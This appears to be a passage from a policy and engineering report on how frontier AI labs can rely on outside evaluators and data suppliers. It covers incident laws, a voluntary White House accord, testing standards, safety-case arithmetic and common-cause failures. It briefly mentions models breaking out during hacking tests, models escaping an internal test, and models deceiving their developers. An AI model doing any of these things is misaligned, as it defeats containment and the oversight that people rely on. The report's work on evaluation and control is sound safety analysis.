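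The law's definition of an incident is also narrow. A "critical safety incident" involves death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The break-ins during Irregular's tests, as the companies have described them, would probably not qualify. California's definition is almost the same.

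An Illinois developer has 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after learning enough to believe that it happened. In California the limit is 15 days, and both states shorten it to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. These duties apply to developers, not evaluators. If an evaluator took three weeks to tell the lab, and the lab used its full 72 hours, Illinois would hear about the incident after 24 days without either missing a legal deadline. A lab has to rely on its contract to make the evaluator report sooner.

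### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord on AI safety. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes its four layers:

- Each company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to make sure they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
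- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law.

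The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, officials and the six companies (with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, which it owns) agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have held a board committee meeting on its compliance. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

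The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors up to a month before settling the standards the auditors will use. An auditor could help by pointing out which draft standards are untestable. But an auditor that helps write the standards will later judge its own work, so someone else should have the final say on them.

The auditors' task is also unclear. Under the accord, they assess whether a company's controls work as intended. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the task as assessing whether the AI systems work as their designers intended. The White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety". Testing a control once a year, testing a model and monitoring a model continuously are different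 jobs that might call for different kinds of firms. A company could hire a firm for any one of them and claim to have met the deadline.

Working "as intended" is a weak test even for controls. Suppose a lab intends to review one transcript in a hundred after each hacking test. If its staff do this every time, the control works as intended and the auditor can report no exceptions, even though the lab would miss nearly every rare break-in. For the audit to be useful, the auditor would also have to judge whether the control was good enough for its purpose.

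The published commitments do not define independence, set a minimum level of access or require companies to publish the findings. The four layers also do not mention controls at a company's suppliers. The promise to stop models from hacking other systems is broad enough to cover outside tests, so a board committee could reasonably ask the auditor to examine those tests.

### Standards a supplier could meet

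A lab can also ask whether a supplier meets a recognised standard. Several are relevant, but they examine very different things.

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, such as those that test drinking water or the strength of steel. An accreditation body sends assessors to check that the laboratory can competently perform particular tests, then lists those tests in the laboratory's accreditation. The laboratory must validate its methods, estimate the uncertainty of its results, keep technical records and monitor the quality of its work, including by comparing results with other laboratories where it can.

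This standard is the most useful one for judging the validity of an AI evaluator's work, but it covers only the tests listed in the evaluator's accreditation. An evaluator might qualify for a well-defined test, such as counting how many of 200 programming tasks a model solves. It would have more trouble qualifying for a test of deception, because researchers have no agreed reference result to compare its method with. The AI lab should read the list rather than assume that accreditation covers everything the evaluator does.

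ISO/IEC 17025 also has a rule that would help with circular reliance. If information from the customer could affect the validity of a result, the testing laboratory must say so in its report and identify which data the customer supplied. Under this rule, an evaluator that relied on an AI lab's statement that the test questions were not in the training data would have to disclose this next to the score. The testing laboratory must also tell the customer and get its approval before passing part of the testing to another organisation.

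The standard covers containment only indirectly. A laboratory must control its surroundings so that they don't spoil the results, for example by keeping dust away from a sample. An open internet connection could break this rule because the model might look up the answers. But containment is meant to protect the outside world from the test, which this rule doesn't require. An assessor might therefore accept an open connection if the evaluator showed that it didn't affect the scores.

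ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. To become certified, a company has to identify its AI risks, assign responsibilities, check its own performance and correct problems. The standard lists controls for the quality, origin and preparation of data, and for dividing responsibilities with suppliers. A company may leave out a control if it can justify doing so, but it has to record the decision in its statement of applicability. A lab should ask a data supplier for that statement as well as the certificate, because if the supplier has left out the control on data provenance, the certificate is not evidence of where the labels came from.

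Even with that control included, the certifier examines the supplier's process and perhaps a few records, but does not check whether the labels in the lab's next delivery are right.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the organisations that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, covering their auditors' competence and how they plan and carry out audits. After the allegations about Delve's SOC reports, a lab has good reason to check who issued a certificate and whether an accreditation body has assessed that certifier against ISO/IEC 42006.

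AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in any outside evaluation. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which later published the conditions for evaluators working inside labs. AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated" (quoted by Charnock and colleagues), so the amount of access needed depends on the claim being tested. Charnock and colleagues point out that AEF-1 does not specify when each method of access is necessary, so the lab and the evaluator still have to agree on that.

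| Standard | Subject | Containment | Validity | Data integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17025 | A laboratory's competence at listed tests | Only where it affects results | Yes, for the listed tests | The laboratory's own records and test items | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Only if the organisation treats it as a risk | No | The process, but not each item | Partly |
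| ISO/IEC 42006 | A certifier's competence to audit against ISO/IEC 42001 | No | No | No | The certifier's handling of clients' information |
| AEF-1 | The conditions under which an evaluator works | Not its purpose | Indirectly, through access | Not its purpose | Left mainly to the contract |

An evaluator could meet all of these standards and still run a hacking test on an open network. To use any of them as evidence of containment, a lab would have to get the evaluator to include its test network in the scope of the assessment, and then check what the assessor tested there.

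### What the rules leave to the contract

Data suppliers get the least attention. The Illinois law lists ten topics that a developer's framework must address, and training data isn't one of them. The EU's AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to document where their training data came from and how they selected it. Signatories of the Code also commit to checking training data for signs of tampering. Those checks could catch deliberately corrupted data, but not a batch whose labellers all made the same honest mistake. None of these rules requires a lab to obtain audit rights over a data company, find out which staffing platform it uses or have an expert re-label a sample.

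The rules on an evaluator's own test environment are almost as limited. The EU Code requires evaluators to have appropriate information security. California's state agency will have to consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when deciding whether to suspend a designated organisation, but the law is unclear on whether a model escaping a test network would count. Neither rule requires anyone to test the connection before a run, monitor it live or name a person who can stop it. American and Australian government guidance covers some of these precautions but is voluntary.

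A lab can adopt the missing terms from banking contracts, such as a right to inspect the test network, notice before a supplier changes subcontractors, and an exit plan that both sides have tested. A small evaluator might struggle if five labs each sent inspectors. European financial firms can deal with this through pooled audits, in which several customers of the same supplier share one team. Labs that use the same evaluator could also share a team to check the test network, while each lab checks the settings on its own servers.

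## Combining supplier evidence into one safety argument

A lab with good contracts can collect many documents from its suppliers, including test reports, network records and lists of who wrote each label. It still has to work out how these documents support its public claim about a model, and what else must be true for the claim to hold. Engineers in aviation, railways and nuclear power set out this reasoning in a safety case.

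### Claims, arguments and evidence

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sketches a safety case for the claim that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. The case consists of claims about the world, evidence such as test results, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims.

Safety arguments mainly use two kinds of reasoning. Decomposition splits a broad claim into narrower ones. For example, a lab can split the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into separate claims about each way an attacker might use it. Substitution replaces a claim that nobody can check directly with a similar one that somebody can. Nobody can watch every future hacker, so a lab might instead claim that the model fails a set of hacking exercises.

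Goemans and colleagues state the assumption behind each argument as a side-claim. Decomposition depends on the list of attacks being complete, and substitution depends on the exercises resembling real hacking.

A defeater is a reason why a claim may fail despite the evidence for it. For instance, commercial pressure might lead evaluators to choose exercises that the model does badly on. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter method to the same template. Under this method, a claim with an unanswered defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it. The team has to refute the defeater, change the argument or the system, or openly accept the defeater as a minor remaining doubt.

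People who want a model released are badly placed to find the defeaters. Barrett and colleagues recommend that challengers inside the organisation look for them first, followed by outsiders. They cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers found a risk of accidental launch.

### An example with two suppliers

Suppose a lab wants to publish the weights of a small model designed for phones. It claims that the model lacks a dangerous cyber ability, meaning that the model could not help a technical person with no security expertise perform as well as a security apprentice at finding and exploiting software flaws.

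The claim is plausible only because the model is small. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on what models could not do, and that this argument would stop working as models improved. It no longer works for the strongest models. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability, so it has to argue that its safeguards prevent harm.

Once the weights are public, an attacker can retrain the phone model on examples of hacking. The lab therefore buys 3,000 worked solutions to hacking exercises from a data company and trains a copy of the model on them. It sends the original and the copy to an outside evaluator, which gives each 100 exercises. The evaluator has set the danger threshold at 30 solved exercises after watching security apprentices attempt the same ones. The original solves 12 and the retrained copy solves 21.

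The lab's claim depends on five links:

- The exercises and the danger line are a good guide to real hacking.
- The evaluator scored the exercises correctly.
- Nothing outside the model, such as a safety filter on the lab's servers, blocked its attempts.
- The bought examples were good enough to bring out what an attacker could bring out.
- The lab releases the same model that the evaluator tested.

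For each supplier, the lab writes down the claim it is relying on, the evidence for that claim, its own obligations, and the remaining doubt.

| | Evaluator | Data company |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model that solves fewer than 30 exercises cannot give the dangerous help | The 3,000 solutions are correct, and security specialists wrote them |
| Supplier's evidence | The apprentices' results and the full transcripts | Records of who wrote each solution, and the result of running it |
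| Condition on the lab | Switch off the hacking filter on the test account | Train the copy thoroughly enough for the examples to have an effect |
| Proof that the lab met it | Settings saved on each day of testing, and a trial request that the filter would normally block | A higher score on similar exercises that the lab kept out of training |
| Doubt that remains | Real attackers may spend longer on a target than the test allowed | Some attackers may have better examples |

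The argument doesn't include the evaluator's network isolation. That belongs in a separate safety case about whether the test itself is safe to run.

### Joining the suppliers' arguments

The evaluator and the data company may never have spoken to each other, so they can't write one argument together. Engineers deal with this by dividing a safety case into modules. *A modular risk concept for complex systems* (2025) gives each guarantee its own module, which contains the reasoning from the evidence to that guarantee. *ACCESS* (2024) describes how Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used diagram format, lets one module refer to a claim that another module supports.

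Someone still has to check that the components fit together. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) describes a method in which engineers assure each component without needing to know about the others. When they assemble the system, they show in a separate step that one component's guarantees satisfy another's assumptions.

In the example, the lab is responsible for this step. Suppose the evaluator assumes that the retrained copy has practised both finding flaws and exploiting them, while the data company guarantees only that its solutions are correct. If 2,900 of the 3,000 solutions begin with a flaw that someone has already pointed out, the copy has had very little practice at finding flaws. Both suppliers have kept their promises, but the copy's low score is weak evidence of what an attacker with better examples could achieve. The lab would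 discover the gap if it tried to derive the evaluator's assumption from the data company's guarantee.

Modules also make the argument easier to update. If the lab switches data suppliers, it can replace one module and recheck its connections to the others.

### How doubt adds up

If the lab is 95 per cent confident in each of the five links, the chance that all five hold is at least 75 per cent (1 − 5 × 0.05), because the chance that at least one fails can't be greater than the five separate chances of failure added together. If the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is about 77 per cent (0.95^5). The lower bound requires no assumption about how the links are related, as Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) confirm in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, although Barrett and colleagues list independence among its assumptions.

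Even with 95 per cent confidence in every link, the lab might have nearly a one in four chance of being wrong about at least one of them. To be 95 per cent confident in the whole argument, it would need about 99 per cent confidence in each link. Barrett and colleagues did the same calculation for a fragment of a cyber safety case with seven parts and found that each part would need 99.3 per cent confidence, which they expect to be extremely difficult to achieve.

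This arithmetic can penalise a careful lab. Each extra claim adds some doubt, so a more detailed argument gets a lower total. The lab could raise its figure from 77 to 81 per cent by deleting the link about the filter, although the filter would be just as likely to have spoiled the test. Partly for this reason, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend simple multiplication for general use and prefer to choose a formula according to how the claims are related. Multiplication is still correct for a chain in which every link is necessary, as long as the lab estimates its confidence in each link assuming that the earlier ones hold.

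### Two evaluators with the same blind spot

The lab could hire a second evaluator to look for dangerous abilities that the first one missed. If each evaluator has a 20 per cent chance of missing a given ability, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4 per cent (0.20 × 0.20).

But they may miss it for the same reason. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and they often estimate its effect with the beta-factor model, which dates from 1975. In the model, β (beta) is the share of each safeguard's failures that come from a cause common to all the safeguards. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, point out that the model assumes a common cause always defeats every safeguard at once. For two evaluators who each miss a hazard with probability *m*, the chance that both miss it is approximately

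β*m* + [(1 − β)*m*]^2

If half of each evaluator's misses have a shared cause, this gives

0.5 × 0.20 + (0.5 × 0.20)^2 = 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11

or 11 per cent, almost three times the figure for independent evaluators.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two evaluators both miss the hazard | Three evaluators all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 5.2% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11% | 10.1% |
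| 100% | 20% | 20% |

If half of the misses have a common cause, adding a third evaluator hardly helps. The lab would do better to make its two existing evaluators less alike.

Rausand and Lundteigen note that several safeguards can fail together if they share software, staff, procedures or surroundings. Two AI evaluators might use the same harness or published exercises, or rely on the same mistaken statement from the lab. A fault at one evaluator can also affect several labs. Irregular, for example, tested models from three.

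For sensors and valves, a checklist in the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 gives values of β between 1 and 10 per cent. No such checklist exists for AI evaluators, so the lab has to estimate β itself. It could plant the same 20 known hazards in both evaluators' tests. Suppose each evaluator misses 4 of them, which matches the assumed 20 per cent. If their misses were independent, they would share about one on average. If they share 3, the formula gives a β of about 74 per cent. With only 20 hazards this is a rough estimate, but it would be a good reason to replace one of the evaluators before hiring a third.

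### What happens when one control is missing

Suppose the lab can't find the saved settings for the hacking filter after the phone model's test. The filter was supposed to be off. If it was on, it may have blocked some of the model's attempts and lowered its score.

The argument shows which claims this affects:

- The evaluator's scoring is unaffected. The models really did solve 12 and 21 exercises under the conditions of the test.
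- The danger line is unaffected, because the apprentices' results had nothing to do with the filter.
- The data company's guarantee is unaffected, and its solutions are still correct.
- The claim that nothing outside the model blocked its attempts is now unsupported.
- The lab can no longer conclude from the original model's score that it lacks the ability.
- The lab also can't conclude that retraining failed to bring out the ability, because the copy used the same account.
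- The main claim is therefore unsupported.

The lab seemed to have two reasons to believe its claim, a test of the original model and a test of the retrained copy, but because of one forgotten setting, neither test now supports it. The suppliers' work is still good, but neither supplier can repair the argument because the lab was responsible for the missing control.

An unsupported claim may still be true, and the lab can check the filter's log if it kept one. If the log contains no blocked requests from the test account, the lab can restore the claim. If the log shows that the filter interfered with 6 of the exercises the retrained copy failed, the lab can count all 6 as successes, which raises the copy's score to 27, still below 30. If the filter interfered with 15 of the failed exercises, the score could have been as high as 36, and the lab has to repeat the test with the filter off.

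Bloomfield and Rushby calculate confidence only after judging an argument logically sound, and an argument with an unsupported link is not sound. The lab therefore should not simply lower its confidence in the filter from 95 to 50 per cent, recalculate the total as 41 per cent and carry on.

Before a test, changing the numbers can still help the lab decide what to check. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) varies the confidence in a single assumption from complete belief to complete disbelief and recalculates confidence in the top claim each time. A lab could do this for each link and focus on the links that change the result most.

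### The objection to the numbers

Someone at the lab has to choose the 95 per cent figure by judgement, because nobody has run the same test under a thousand different filters and counted how often the claim held. Multiplying several such figures can make the result look like a measurement.

Graydon and Holloway make this objection in detail in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), a review for NASA of 12 methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments. Most of the inventors had supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible answer, but Graydon and Holloway found examples that gave implausible answers for most of the methods.

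In one, a system's safety depended on a complete list of hazards. When they cut confidence in the list from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0 to 86.4 per cent. They concluded that such methods need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether a critical system is safe enough.

An average can also hide a weak claim. If a lab is 95 per cent confident in 19 claims and 5 per cent confident in the twentieth, the average is 90.5 per cent, even though the twentieth claim may be essential to the argument.

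Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their method avoids these results because they reject unsound arguments before calculating anything. They also argue that words can mislead as badly as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, people interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, which contributed to the failure. They also cite the Challenger disaster as an example of misleading numbers. Engineers had serious doubts about a seal in cold weather, but managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk.

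Bloomfield and Rushby's own method can give odd answers too. In one example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and a separate analysis gives 90 per cent. Together they give 99.5 per cent if the two checks are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 90 per cent, their confidence that the checks are different enough, and get 89.5 per cent. That is lower than the 95 per cent from testing alone, although a second favourable check shouldn't reduce confidence.

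Barrett and colleagues tried to make the estimates less subjective by using AI models to simulate experts. They ran the process ten times, and the results varied little. But this shows only that the process is repeatable, because the models may all make the same mistake, which would be another common-cause failure.

A lab can partly test its own judgement. Suppose that over the past two years it rated 40 links as 95 per cent likely to hold, and later found that 6 had failed. It should have expected about 2 failures. If those ratings had been right and the links independent, 6 or more would have failed only about once in 70 times. The lab has been overconfident, perhaps by more than it knows, since it may not have found every failure.

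Numbers like these are most useful for comparing arguments and finding weak links. In the example, the lab could use the 77 per cent to decide that it needs more evidence, but it shouldn't publish the figure as the probability that the model is safe. Goemans and colleagues express their safety threshold in words because they thought a numerical one would suggest more rigour than anyone could yet achieve.

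### When to rely on a supplier

A lab can't check everything its suppliers do. How much it should do itself depends on how much harm a failure could cause and whether the lab would notice in time to prevent that harm.

| | The lab would notice in time | The failure could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Limited harm | Rely on the supplier's evidence. Example: files in a format that the training software would reject | Repeat a sample of the work. Example: labels that teach a model to be polite |
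| Severe harm | Test the supplier's control directly. Example: cancelling access keys, where any misuse would appear in the lab's own log | Test the control before each use if that would settle the matter. Otherwise, repeat the work independently. Example: an open test network, or a test that underestimates a dangerous ability |

Even in the top left box, the lab has to meet its own conditions, because the supplier's evidence doesn't cover them.

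The phone model belongs in the bottom right box. If the evaluator has underestimated what the model can do, the lab may not find out until criminals are using it, and the lab can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. An open network is equally serious, but one attempt to connect can reveal it. No quick check can establish what a model is unable to do, so the lab needs a second team to evaluate the phone model.

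That team doesn't have to repeat everything. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors who repeat a lab's tests usually concentrate on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. Here, that means the retrained copy's score of 21. A model that solves 30 per cent of such exercises in the long run would score 21 or lower on a set of 100 about 3 per cent of the time. It would be much less likely to score as low as the original's 12.

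The lab should bring work in-house when failures would be severe and hidden, if the supplier won't let anyone test its controls and nobody else can repeat the work. It should also consider doing so if the supplier's guarantee has so many conditions that the lab is already doing most of the work. But the lab then loses the supplier's independence, and its own staff can make mistakes too, as OpenAI's did when models escaped from an internal test. Outsiders can restore some independence by reviewing the method, as they did for gpt-oss.

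Whatever the lab decides, it should record the decision. An entry for the phone model might read, "We rely on this evaluator's scores for version 3.2 of the model until March 31." Without an end date, the lab could still be citing the same test two models later. The entry should also name the person responsible and the claims that depend on the scores.

### When to suspend reliance

Brundage and colleagues recommend thorough periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and continuous software monitoring of things that change quickly, such as settings. New releases and serious incidents should also trigger reviews.

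A lab can apply the same idea to its suppliers by deciding in advance which events will suspend its reliance:

- The supplier has an incident, or another of its customers has one that involves the same control.
- The lab plans to send a model more capable than any for which the supplier has tested its controls.
- The supplier changes its owner, an important sub-supplier, its test software or the people who run the work.
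- The lab retrains the model, gives it new tools or changes the settings of the test account.
- A check fails. For example, the supplier misses too many planted errors, or the record of a network check is missing.
- The supplier refuses access that it had agreed to give.
- The end date passes.

The lab should suspend only the claims that depend on the affected control. If an evaluator loses an access key, the lab should stop sending that evaluator confidential models, but can keep using last month's scores unless someone could have used the key to change them. If the evaluator's scoring software has a bug, the lab has to suspend every claim based on the scores it produced, including public claims. The lab should announce the suspension publicly, because readers may also be relying on those claims.

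When the lab doesn't yet know how far a problem extends, it should suspend more than it expects to have to. Anthropic did this in July, when it stopped all its cyber evaluations before it had found any incident of its own.

The person who decides whether to rely on a supplier should not also be responsible for releasing the model on time. Before relying on a supplier again after a problem, that person should see evidence of what went wrong, proof that the supplier has fixed it rather than a promise to be more careful, and new results for any test the problem could have affected.

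### What the checks cost

Repeating tests takes staff, computing power and time, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a full repeat can be expensive. An exact repeat may also be impossible, because models give different answers on different runs and labs may be unable to share some of the software. Suspending a supplier may delay a release, which gives labs a reason to overlook warning signs.

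Record-keeping would take up a larger share of staff time at small evaluators than at large ones. If five labs each commissioned 10 tests a year from the same evaluator, and each test required 20 hours of record-keeping, the evaluator would spend 1,000 hours a year on records. With three staff, each working 1,700 hours a year, that would be about 20 per cent of their time. With 60 staff, it would be about 1 per cent.

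Rules meant to make each test more reliable could make the whole set of tests less reliable, because some small evaluators would give up this work or never start. The Frontier Model Forum says few organisations can do it well even now. If only two large evaluators remained, labs would find it harder to hire a second team with different methods, and more of the evaluators' misses might share a cause.

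Labs can reduce the burden on suppliers by agreeing on one form for the evidence, paying for the time spent filling it in, and offering small evaluators a test environment they have already checked. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that organisations without all the expertise they need could work as subcontractors or form consortia. A three-person team with an original test of deception could then leave network security to a larger partner.

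Labs should also ask for less evidence when an evaluator reports a danger. If a small team reports that the phone model can break into a server, the team can send the transcript and the lab can reproduce the attack that afternoon, without first reviewing a year of the team's records. The lab needs the full set of checks only when it wants to use the team's failure to find a danger as evidence that the model is safe.
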